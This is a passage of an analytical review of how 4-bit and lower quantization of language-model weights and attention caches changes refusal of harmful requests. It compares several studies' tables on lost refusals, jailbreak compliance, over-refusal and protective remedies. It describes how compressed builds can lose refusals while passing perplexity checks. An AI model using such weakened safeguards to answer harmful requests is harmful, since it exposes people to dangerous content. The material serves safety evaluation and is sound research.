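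| Model | Refusal rate at 16 bits | Refusal flips | HaluEval flips | TruthfulQA flips | BBQ flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 4.8% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 14.4% | 11.0% | 8.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91.5% | 5.2% | 13.8% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 90.6% | 17.7% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.2% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.3% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
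| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63.1% | 28.1% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 0.7% |

On average, 8.8% of refusal decisions flipped, compared with 9.1% on HaluEval, 6.2% on TruthfulQA and 1.1% on BBQ. The flip rate for refusal varied the most between models.

Among the statistically significant changes, the refusal rate fell in four models and rose in none, while HaluEval accuracy rose in three and fell in three. If that pattern holds more widely, 4-bit rounding may push small models towards compliance. Symmetric noise would not have this effect if most requests were about as far from the decision boundary on the refusal side as on the compliance side. The HaluEval results are less reliable than the refusal results. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the change in accuracy ranged from +9.8 to −13.6 points depending on how Abbas and colleagues scored the answers.

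The comparison also depends on how many questions in each test are close calls. Small models probably answer many HaluEval questions by narrow margins, since they score near chance on that test. A fair comparison would match refusals with other decisions that have similar margins.

There is some evidence that margins predict flips across different kinds of decision. Blagojevich and Sunderland describe work by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, who found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. Their fitted rule predicted flip rates in 16 language models with a median error of one percentage point. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) writes the rule as

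m′ ≈ c × m + b

where m is the original margin, m′ is the margin after quantization, and c is usually below 1. In the small decision model that *Sirius-Tiamat* tested, c stayed close to 1 but b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. Rounding there reduced every margin by about the same amount, with some added noise.

Shrinking the margin or shifting it downward makes flips more likely. Suppose a refusal has a margin of 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a flip is then 2.3%. If compression multiplies the margin by 0.7 (c = 0.7, b = 0), the chance rises to 8.1%. If compression instead lowers the margin by 1.23 (c = 1, b = −1.23), the chance rises to 22%. A downward shift larger than the original margin would flip more than half of such decisions, so it could explain losses that are too large for symmetric noise to produce.

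Reward models, which never refuse anything, show a similar pattern. Nearly all their flips occur within two noise units of the boundary, and *The Vulnerability Window* reports that smaller models make a larger share of their decisions there. In one family compressed to NF4, the share of decisions in that range fell from 25% in the 0.6-billion-weight model to 7% in the 8-billion-weight model, and the share that flipped fell from 6.8% to 1.2%. These flips could leave accuracy almost unchanged. In a 1-billion-weight model, 60 decisions got worse and 59 got better, so accuracy moved by only 0.03 points.

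Small models may therefore be fragile for a reason that has little to do with refusal. But the noise formula was less accurate for chat models acting as judges, which are more similar to the models that refuse. For one build of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

Compression can also change answers involving social bias without affecting average scores. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models. In some cases, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) reports that an 8-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B gave biased answers 15.1 points less often, although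 its accuracy fell by less than half a point.

In larger models, refusal can survive compression better than related behaviours. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) asked compressed models to continue articles that open with a stereotype. At full precision, the models usually challenged or corrected the stereotype, or declined to continue, all of which Ferrara calls rebuttals. The audit also included direct harmful requests, alarming but harmless requests, and multiple-choice bias questions.

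| Model | Bits per weight | Change in rebuttals | Other checks that worsened by at least 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.24 | +1.4 | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.79 | −24.8 | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.27 | −53.7 | Multiple-choice bias (−20.0) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.22 | −27.6 | Refusal (−5.7), alarming requests (−3.1) |
| Bonsai-27B | 1.13 | −28.4 | Multiple-choice bias (−7.7) |

Bonsai-27B is a version of the Qwen model that its developer retrained to work with 1-bit weights. In all four builds below 3 bits, rebuttals fell much more than refusals of harmful requests. Builds at 4 bits or more kept their rebuttals. These include two files labeled "3-bit" that use 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight because they store some parts of the model more precisely.

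Some rebuttals were lost because compression damaged the model's writing in general. The 2.79-bit Qwen build repeated its prompt in 26% of its answers, and the rebuttal rate fell by only 3 points among its other answers. Gemma and Bonsai mostly kept writing, but their rebuttal rates still fell by 27.5 and 25 points. A likely explanation for the difference is that direct harmful requests trigger refusal by a wide margin, while requests to continue an article trigger objections less strongly.

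Results on over-refusal support the same conclusion. Abbas and colleagues gave their models 250 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous. At 4 bits, the average refusal rate across all eight models rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%. But it rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose refusal rate for harmful requests changed by less than a point. Low dimensionality is a poor explanation for this contrast, because over-refusal seems to occupy more dimensions than refusal of harmful requests. The contrast may instead arise because harmless requests that sound dangerous are more likely to be close calls.

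Audits show that some builds refuse less often even when their quality scores reveal no problem, but they don't identify the cause. Refusal may be fragile because it depends on few directions, but narrow margins, a shift towards compliance, a small safety update lost to rounding, or damage to later layers could all produce the same drop. Builds also tend to differ in rounding, calibration text and software all at once. Separating these causes requires experiments that damage the same model in controlled ways.

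## Experiments with noise and matched weight errors

Adding random noise is the simplest controlled way to damage a model. If refusal is fragile in general, noise should weaken it more than the model's other abilities.

### Random noise

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added normally distributed noise to either the weights or the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also quantized the model to 4 bits. After each change, they measured average accuracy on 11 general tasks and the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. For the original model, that share was 10.7% with one classifier and 8.3% with another. The table gives changes in percentage points.

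| Disturbance | Accuracy | Harmful answers, HarmBench classifier | Harmful answers, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation noise, lowest level | −2.8 | +3.5 | +3.7 |
| Weight noise, lowest level | −2.9 | +4.0 | +2.7 |
| 4-bit weights | −2.5 | +10.3 | +10.0 |
| Activation noise, 10% of normal variation | −10.9 | +15.0 | +29.0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | −11.7 | +15.0 | +28.7 |

Light noise lowered safety and accuracy by about the same number of points, so refusal does not look especially fragile in the first two rows. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered accuracy slightly less than light noise did but raised harmful answers by about three times as much. Under heavy damage, noise and rounding had almost the same effect on these two measures, but rounding was still worse on a third, which detects refusal phrases.

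The noise that Liu and colleagues added is an imperfect comparison for quantization error because it had the same scale across all the weights, whereas a quantizer's error depends on the range of each block of weights. Kaya points out a similar gap in a study by Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025), who found that noise in the activations reduces safety but did not match the noise to a quantizer's error.

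Noise can also seem to favour compliance more than it does. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that pushing activations in a random direction could raise the share of harmful requests that models answered from 0%, where it could only rise, to between 1% and 13%. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and noise flips 5% of its decisions, regardless of the original decision. The model loses about five refusals and gains almost none, even though the noise did not favour compliance.

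A lost refusal does not always become a harmful answer. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Moderate noise cut Ouro-1.4B's refusal rate from 73% to 24%, but only a minority of the new on-topic answers complied with the harmful request. Others were unfinished reasoning or harmless role-play. Noise four times as strong removed refusals but produced broken or off-topic text. Something similar may have happened in Llama-3-8B at the highest level of activation noise, where Llama Guard's figure rose to 63% while the HarmBench classifier's fell slightly.

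### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested whether any weight error as large as 4-bit rounding would change refusal, or whether the change depends on the error's pattern. The experiment used three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one condition, the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the opening of a compliant reply, and Kaya measured how often they continued into harmful content. In the other, they received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply themselves. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision, so its compliance rate could rise or fall substantially.

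Kaya first measured how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. Running the same weights twice gave identical text. An 8-bit build, which predicted text about as well as the original, reproduced only 7% to 35% of the original's replies word for word, and the verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of requests. Because the changes in verdict nearly cancelled out, Kaya judged each 4-bit build by the net change in the number of harmful replies rather than the total number of changed verdicts.

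The table shows the net shifts in percentage points. A positive number means more compliance.

| Model | 8 bits, opening supplied | 4 bits, opening supplied | 4 bits, own opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The tests compare the number of prompts that flipped each way, which should be about equal if rounding had no net effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, 68 replies became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful. In Llama-3.2-3B, 13 jailbreak prompts began to work and 54 stopped working.

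Kaya first noticed the Llama result on a separate set of 200 prompts, where the drop was 14.5 points, so it needed to be tested on new prompts. The drop appeared again on the 400 new prompts. Qwen3-4B had seemed to become 10 points more compliant on the first set, but the increase shrank to 3.8 points on the new one, so 200 prompts were too few for even a large shift to be reliable.

The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift is uncertain because another language model judged the replies. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build had written which. These labels gave a shift of 19.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide because Kaya labelled every pair on which the judge's two verdicts differed but only a sample of the rest. For Qwen2.5-3B, 25 labelled pairs represented 393 in which the judge had found neither reply harmful. Kaya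 and the judge mostly disagreed about replies that reached the length limit just as they began to comply. Both sets of labels showed a shift towards harm, as did Llama Guard's, which gave a shift of 11.0 points.

The two conditions differ in both their prompts and who opens the reply. To separate these factors, Kaya supplied a generic compliant opening for replies to the jailbreak prompts. Llama's shift fell to −1.3 points, so the shift on these prompts seems to depend on how the model begins its reply. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift either. Its extra harmful replies may depend on a more strongly compliant opening or on the kind of request.

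### Safer, or just readier to refuse?

To check whether the 10-point drop in compliance with jailbreaks was an improvement, Kaya gave the models harmless requests, some plain and some written in the style of a jailbreak. The table shows how often the models refused at full precision and at 4 bits.

| Model | Plain harmless requests | Harmless requests in jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% → 19.6% | 8.6% → 7.6% |
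| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2% → 16.8% | 9.5% → 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% → 18.8% | 21.0% → 12.4% |

Under the margin model, the 4-bit Llama build shows no sign of having become better at telling harmful jailbreak-style requests from harmless ones. If the readings behind refusal are normally distributed in each group, an upward shift of about 0.27 standard deviations would raise the share of harmful prompts not answered from 55.0% to 65.2%, and a shift of about 0.28 would raise the share of harmless ones refused from 9.5% to 15.2%. The two shifts are almost equal, as if rounding had raised every reading by the same amount and left the gap between the groups unchanged. The figure for harmless prompts comes from only 210 requests, so the close match is partly luck.

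Lost capability does not explain the shifts either. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, damaged text prediction the most in all three models, but it changed Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour by only −0.7 points when the opening was supplied.

### Building errors of the same size

For every weight matrix W that the quantizer rounds, Kaya computed the rounding error

E = Ŵ − W

where Ŵ is the rounded matrix. Kaya then built uncompressed models with other errors in place of E. The four weights that shared one scale in the earlier rounding example show how this works.

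| Build | Errors in the four weights | Sum of squares | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rounding, W + E | 0, +0.06, −0.05, 0 | 0.0061 | |
| Mirror image, W − E | 0, −0.06, +0.05, 0 | 0.0061 | The sign of every error |
| Shuffled | −0.05, 0, 0, +0.06 | 0.0061 | Which weight gets which error |
| Gaussian | +0.04, −0.05, +0.02, −0.04 | 0.0061 | The errors themselves |
| Half size, W + ½E | 0, +0.03, −0.025, 0 | 0.0015 | The size |

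Kaya shuffled the errors only within blocks of 64 weights, so each block kept the same set of error values. For the Gaussian builds, Kaya drew normally distributed noise and rescaled it so that each row of the matrix had the same total squared error as under rounding. These builds damaged text prediction about as much as real rounding did, or somewhat more.

Kaya also built W + E as an uncompressed model, to check that the effect came from the error and not from the software that runs compressed files. The uncompressed version reproduced both shifts, with changes of +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama-3.2-3B.

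The next table shows the results for the two cases in which the 4-bit build had shifted, again in percentage points of compliance.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, own opening |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three builds | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three builds | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
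| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random builds of Qwen2.5-3B averaged +0.4 points and the six of Llama-3.2-3B averaged −1.1, and neither average differed significantly from zero. If any error of this size broke refusal, the random builds should generally have become more compliant, but only seven of the twelve did, and the other five became less compliant.

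### Why the real error acts in proportion to its size

The margin model explains this pattern. Let gᵢ be the rate at which a refusal's margin changes with weight i, and let eᵢ be the error in that weight. For small errors, the change in the margin is approximately

Δm ≈ g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + g₃e₃ + …

Flipping the sign of every error flips the sign of the sum, and halving every error halves the sum. Random errors have no consistent relationship with the gᵢ, so the sum is zero on average, but any one set of random errors can still give a sizeable sum.

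Larger errors add terms that depend on squares and products of the errors. Those terms keep their sign when the errors reverse. Comparing the real build with its mirror image separates the two parts:

part that reverses = (real − mirror) / 2

part that does not = (real + mirror) / 2

These are +4.6 and +1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, and −7.0 and −3.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B. Up to a third of Llama's shift might therefore come from a general tendency to refuse more when perturbed.

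Unlike the shift in compliance, the damage to text prediction grows roughly with the square of the error. Kaya measured how well each build predicted the original model's own replies. The original is already close to the best possible predictor of those replies, so an error in either direction makes the build worse. In Llama, the half-size error caused only 13% of the full error's damage to prediction but 56% of its shift in compliance. It raised perplexity on those replies by about 0.5%, which most people would ignore, but lowered compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 percentage points. As the error is reduced, a build can therefore pass a perplexity check well before its refusal behaviour returns to normal.

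### Different builds, different shifts

If the pattern of the error matters, quantizers that round differently should shift compliance differently even at the same number of bits, and in Kaya's experiments they did. AWQ made Qwen2.5-3B 4.8 points more compliant but raised Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by only 1.0 point. GPTQ made Llama 5.2 points less compliant. The GPTQ build of Qwen was broken, so Kaya left it out. Q4_K_M had no significant net effect on either model, although the verdict changed on 15.8% of Qwen's replies and 11.5% of Llama's.

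Storage size does not explain the difference. Q4_K_M used 5 bits per weight, and so did a build of Qwen2.5-3B made by simple rounding in blocks of 32, but the rounded build became 4.1 points more compliant. Audits of the same model can therefore disagree, as many do, because they tested different builds.

The MXFP4 result in Llama-3.2-3B fits this pattern less well. The MXFP4 error had almost nothing in common with the error from simple rounding (cosine similarity 0.07), yet it reduced compliance with jailbreak prompts by 16.0 points, more than simple rounding did. Two of the three shuffled builds also clearly reduced compliance. Llama may become more likely to refuse under a broad class of errors that includes these but not Gaussian noise or the errors from AWQ and Q4_K_M.

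### Readings along the refusal direction

Kaya also measured how each build changed the reading along the original model's refusal direction, just before the model generated its part of the reply. A lower reading should mean more compliance.

When Qwen2.5-3B's replies began with a supplied opening, the 4-bit build lowered the reading by 0.80 and its mirror image raised it by 0.13, both as expected. But one of the Gaussian builds and MXFP4 also lowered it, by 0.66 and 0.61, without making the model noticeably more compliant. When the model wrote its own openings, the 4-bit build lowered the reading by 1.42, but compliance did not rise. Across 15 builds, the correlation between the change in reading and the change in compliance was −0.44, which was not statistically significant.

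The real error and its mirror image have unequal effects, which suggests an explanation. By the same calculation as before, about −0.47 of the change in the reading reverses when the error's sign is flipped, and about −0.34 does not. Many kinds of error may therefore lower this reading a little in Qwen2.5-3B, whatever they do to its behaviour. If so, someone who looked only at the activations would conclude that refusal is generally fragile, even though the replies don't show this.

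The readings predicted compliance slightly better in Llama-3.2-3B, where the correlation across 14 builds was −0.54 and just reached significance. But the readings changed little, by +0.13 for the 4-bit build and −0.13 for its mirror image. Doubling the error lowered the reading by 0.33, which should have made the model more compliant, but compliance fell more than in any other build.

### When noise predicts too few flips

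Kaya describes an earlier comparison of rounding with noise for refusal, made by Razan and Shivam (2026) in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*. They looked at the margin on the first token of the reply, which typically determines whether a model refuses or complies. Noise spread evenly over all directions in the weights predicted fewer flips than real 4-bit rounding caused. The refusals that flipped were those with the smallest margins in the original model.

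Low-confidence decisions were also the most likely to flip in reward models and in answers about social bias. In the smaller of the two decision models that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested, the original version gave its chosen option a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions. Those questions accounted for 90% of the flips in the Q4_K_M version.

*The Vulnerability Window* reports that, in chat models acting as judges, the flips the noise formula missed were in decisions with margins of three to five noise units. Rounding error may affect some prompts much more than others, in which case an average noise level would understate the risk for the worst-affected prompts.

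These results are compatible with Kaya's because Razan and Shivam counted flips, whereas Kaya measured the net shift after flips in opposite directions had cancelled out. A rounding error could flip more decisions than noise of equal size without favouring compliance.

### Is refusal generally fragile?

Kaya's results suggest that weight changes as large as those from 4-bit rounding do not always weaken a model's refusal. Kaya also cites Peng and colleagues (2024), who found that random weight changes up to a certain size leave a model's average safety intact.

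It is less clear whether rounding error is special. Kaya calls both shifts "rounding-specific", but there were only six random builds per model, and they varied widely. In Llama-3.2-3B, their standard deviation was about 5 points, which puts the real build less than two standard deviations from their average. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap was nearly three standard deviations. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the random draws. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where the 4-bit build had already shifted, and a build picked for its large shift will tend to look unusual beside random ones. Perhaps every error of this size, rounded or random, shifts a model in its own direction, and the shifts in these two builds happened to be large.

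Results from Liu and colleagues and from Razan and Shivam give some evidence that rounding does more than noise does. But Liu and colleagues' comparison at light damage used only one build with 4-bit weights, and another quantizer might have shifted the same model less or in the opposite direction.

All three of Kaya's models are small, and Kaya was the only human labeller. The hand labels cover only the condition with a supplied opening, so the Llama result depends on language-model judges. The main judge was itself a 4-bit build and missed many harmful replies when Kaya checked it. Kaya's models always picked the most likely token, whereas people usually run chat models with some randomness.

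The test conditions also put many decisions close to the boundary, where small errors matter most. With no opening supplied, the original Qwen2.5-3B complied with 1.6% of the 562 plain harmful requests, and its 4-bit build complied with 4.3%. That increase is statistically significant but much smaller than the 6.2-point increase Kaya found with the opening supplied. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction, and otherwise comparing each 4-bit build with its own original.

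## Experiments on a compressed attention cache

Kaya changed only a model's weights. Serving software can also round the numbers in the attention cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. A smaller cache leaves room for longer conversations or more users on the same chip. Xu and colleagues describe cache quantization as a production default in serving programs such as vLLM. Xia, Wu and colleagues write in *Kitty* that 4-bit caches preserve accuracy but 2-bit caches often reduce it, especially when a model reasons over long texts.

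Xu and colleagues tested whether refusal survives this rounding, and whether selective protection can restore it when it does not.

### How many refusals each model lost

The researchers tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, keeping the weights at 16 bits. They rounded each layer's keys and values as the layer produced them and converted them straight back, so attention used the rounded numbers. The main test was AdvBench, a set of 520 plain harmful requests. The WildGuard classifier labelled each reply as refusal or compliance and agreed with human labels on 94% of 200 replies.

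The main measure is the share of lost refusals:

lost refusals = (requests refused at 16 bits but answered after rounding) / (requests refused at 16 bits)

It ignores flips in the other direction, from answering to refusing.

The table gives lost refusals on AdvBench, with perplexity as a multiple of its 16-bit value.

| Model | Lost at 4 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits | Lost at 3 bits | Perplexity at 3 bits | Lost at 2 bits |
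|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 6,900× | 80.6% | 10,700× | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 1.03× | 17.1% | 1.35× | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.6% | 1.10× | 11.4% | 2.58× | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | 1.03× | 20.1% | 1.26× | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 1.19× | 43.7% | 4.95× | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 1.09× | 51.6% | 9.06× | 85.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.8% | 1.03× | 2.4% | 2.40× | 87.2% |
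| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.12× | 1.7% | 4.81× | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 1.02× | 0.8% | 1.52× | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2% | 1.10× | 1.2% | 3.63× | 98.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 1.02× | 1.2% | 1.20× | 50.0% |

No bit count below 8 was safe for every model. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 3.2% of its refusals. At 2 bits, every model lost at least half of its refusals, but perplexity also rose about tenfold or more, so an ordinary perplexity check would have caught the damage.

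Xu and colleagues emphasize the cases where refusals disappear while perplexity stays low, but in the last five models in the table, refusal held up better than text prediction. A 3-bit cache raised these models' perplexity to between 1.2 and 4.8 times its original value but eliminated at most 2.4% of their refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often, although its perplexity almost quintupled.

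### Mistral: mostly churn

Mistral-7B is the paper's main example of a silent failure. With a 4-bit cache, it stopped refusing 50 of the 328 requests it had originally refused, while its perplexity rose by 3%. But its total refusals fell only from 328 to 322, or from 63.1% to 61.9% of requests, so it must also have started refusing 44 requests that it had previously answered. With a 3-bit cache, it refused slightly more requests than the original. Mixtral-8x7B stopped refusing about 40 requests at 4 bits and started refusing about 40 others.

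The margin model predicts this result when noise has no preferred direction and many requests lie close to the boundary, as they probably do in a model that refuses only 63% of plain harmful requests. Although the flips matter to anyone relying on a particular refusal, Mistral as a whole hardly became more compliant.

Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a silent loss. At 4 bits, its perplexity also rose by 3%, and its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 88.5%. At 3 bits, its perplexity rose by 26%, and its refusal rate fell to 74.6%, with about 96 refusals lost and only 6 gained.

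### Qwen: a broken model

Qwen-2.5-7B refused 99% of the AdvBench requests at full precision and 10% with a 4-bit cache. A chain of fragile steps might explain this loss, but a simpler explanation is that the model had stopped working. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000. Even at 6 bits it was 1,803, or 277 times the original. (The paper calls this a 1,803-fold rise, but 1,803 is the perplexity itself.)

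General tests show the same breakdown. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that a plain 4-bit cache cut Qwen-2.5-7B's average accuracy on multiple-choice tests from 71.7% to 34.7%, about what guessing would achieve. Xu and colleagues also ran IFEval, which checks whether a model follows formatting instructions:

| Bits in Qwen's cache | IFEval prompts passed | Refusals lost on AdvBench |
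|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69.5% | |
| 8 | 59.9% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 16.8% | not reported |
| 4 | 16.6% | 90.3% |

With the attention cache compressed to 8 bits, Qwen failed 23% of the IFEval prompts it had passed before, but it lost only one of its 515 refusals. Its ability to follow instructions therefore began to fail before its refusals did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal breaks first.

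It is also unclear what compliance means for text this damaged. By WildGuard's labels, the 4-bit version refused 97% of the harmless requests in one test set but only 10% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, which no sensible refusal policy would do. Human labels on a small sample did support the 90% compliance rate on AdvBench. Elsewhere, though, WildGuard labelled short, incoherent replies as refusals. Llama-3.1-8B gave such replies to 16 requests when the researchers rounded both the keys and the values, but it gave fluent harmful answers to the same requests when they rounded only the keys.

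*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* distinguishes two effects of weight quantization. These are signal degradation, in which a model's computation keeps its normal pattern but loses precision, and computation collapse, in which the pattern breaks down. Mistral's 4-bit cache looks like signal degradation, and Qwen's looks like computation collapse. Mistral's flipped replies diverged from the originals after an average of about eight tokens, while all 465 of Qwen's diverged at the first token.

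Qwen's failure can also happen on real serving software. Xu and colleagues ran the model in vLLM with two 8-bit floating-point caches, which space values at the top of the range further apart than an evenly spaced 8-bit grid does. The model lost 7 of 99 refusals with one format and 30 with the coarser one, so an 8-bit cache is not always safe.

### Rounding one layer at a time

To locate the damage, Xu and colleagues rounded one layer's cache to 3 bits and left the others at 16. For this scan they used a smaller set of 63 prompts and a single scale for the whole layer, which is harsher than the one scale per token used in the main tests.

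In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone flipped 68.8% of refusals. In Mistral-7B, the worst layer flipped 34.2%, and 12 of the 32 layers each flipped more than 10%. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each flipped more than 10%. No single layer of Gemma-2-9B flipped more than 5.4%.

The scan's results depend on the prompts and the quantizer. On AdvBench, no layer of Yi flipped more than 5.9% of refusals. Qwen's last layer flipped 56.3% of refusals with one scale for the whole layer and none with one scale per token, so the scan can flag a layer that causes no trouble in practice.

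Rounding more layers also did not always do more damage. Rounding Yi's first 13 layers flipped 91.2% of refusals, but rounding all 48 flipped only 70.6%. Garbled replies counted as refusals could explain why heavier damage sometimes looks safer.

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou's conference version of the study, uses these patterns to reconcile single-direction and multi-direction accounts of refusal. It places models on a spectrum from concentrated to distributed refusal and attributes a model's position to its training after the general stage, not its architecture. The layer scan is weak evidence for this account. A model could use one refusal direction that many layers contribute to, or several directions that all depend on one layer. The eleven models also differ in architecture, general training and safety training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect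 of any one.

### The Per-Channel Reduction score

Xu and colleagues next asked why rounding a layer caused flips. They took the layer that had flipped the most refusals, which they call the critical layer, and rounded it twice, once with a shared scale and once with a separate scale for each channel. The Per-Channel Reduction score is the share of flips that separate scales prevent:

score = 1 − (flips with separate scales) / (flips with a shared scale)

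In Qwen-2.5-7B, 33 of 48 refusals flipped with a shared scale and 15 flipped with separate scales, so the score is 1 − 15/33 = 54.5%. In Mistral-7B, flips fell from 13 to 3, which gives 76.9%. In Gemma-2-9B, they fell from 3 to 0, which gives 100%, but this score is based on only three prompts.

A high score should mean that refusal depends on ordinary channels, which lose precision under a shared scale, and a low score that it depends on the outlier channels themselves. The choice of remedy depends on the score and on how many layers flip more than 20% of refusals on their own. The two remedies are keeping the worst layers at 16 bits and grouping, which gives each group of 64 channels its own scale.

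| Score | Three or fewer such layers | Four or more such layers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Worst layers at 16 bits | Worst layers at 16 bits |
| 30% to 70% | Grouping, with the worst layer at 16 bits | Grouping, with the worst three at 16 bits |
| Above 70% | Grouping alone | Grouping, with the worst three or four at 16 bits |

The paper reports that the score indicated the right direction in all nine of its main models and in a tenth model from another family. But no model in the main results scored below 50%, so the row for low scores went untested. A prediction that finer scales would help every model at least a little would have been just as accurate.

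The remedies that Xu and colleagues report do not always follow their rule. Three models scored between 50% and 56%, for which the rule combines grouping with full-precision layers. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini got full-precision layers without grouping, and Yi-1.5-9B got grouping alone.

The score also depends on the prompts. On AdvBench, Qwen's score rose to 74.2% and Mistral's fell to 64.4%, so the two models swapped categories. Applying the rule to those scores would have meant using only grouping on Qwen, which hardly helps it.

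A further test used KIVI, an existing cache quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale. If the score measures how much finer scales help, models with high scores should benefit most. At 2 bits, KIVI preserved 96.8% of the refusals that would otherwise have been lost in Gemma, which had the highest score, but only 22.1% in DeepSeek-7B, which had the second highest. Across the eight models tested, the rank correlation between score and benefit was only about 0.14. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not reliably predict the size of the benefit.

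### What protection achieved and what it cost

The remedies themselves worked better than the score. The table shows lost refusals on AdvBench.

| Model | Bits | No protection | First two layers at 16 bits | Groups of 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

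Keeping the two layers picked out by the layer scan at full precision restored almost all of Qwen's lost refusals. Selecting two layers by how much attention they receive instead left 88.9% of refusals lost, so the choice of layers mattered. For Mistral and Gemma, grouping worked better than protecting layers.

The paper puts the memory cost of Qwen's two layers at 7%, but this is the share of layers protected (two of 28). A 16-bit layer takes four times the space of a 4-bit one, so the true increase over a uniform 4-bit cache is

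(26 × 4 + 2 × 16) / (28 × 4) = 1.21

or 21%. The protected cache averages 4.9 bits per value, still far smaller than an 8-bit one, so this is a good bargain.

Grouping also increases memory use by more than the reported 3%. If each group stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, it adds half a bit per value. That is 3% of a 16-bit cache, but 12.5% of a 4-bit cache and 25% of a 2-bit one. A cache with one scale per token already stores a few of these numbers, so switching it to groups adds slightly less.

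For Phi-3.5-mini, the remedy loses its advantage once its overhead is corrected. Keeping 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 3 cut lost refusals from 43.8% to 6.9%. The paper lists a 47% overhead, but this cache averages 9.1 bits per value, about three times the size of a cache kept entirely at 3 bits. A plain 8-bit cache is smaller and lost only 0.6% of refusals.

### When protecting more layers does worse

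Adding more full-precision layers did not always help Qwen. Starting from the first layer, Xu and colleagues protected one more at a time:

| Layers at 16 bits | Refusals lost, of 515 | Share lost | Extra memory over a 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 465 | 90.3% | 0% |
| First | 28 | 5.4% | 11% |
| First two | 10 | 1.9% | 21% |
| First three | 3 | 0.6% | 32% |
| First four | 30 | 5.8% | 43% |
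| First five | 6 | 1.2% | 54% |

Protecting the fourth layer raised the number of lost refusals from 3 to 30, and protecting the fifth lowered it to 6. The same rise appeared at four layers with the smaller prompt set, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a clean full-precision signal disrupts the first rounded layer after it, because that layer works better with inputs that are already degraded. But every partly protected cache has a boundary where a rounded layer follows a full-precision one, so this explanation holds only if the boundary after the fourth layer is unusually harmful.

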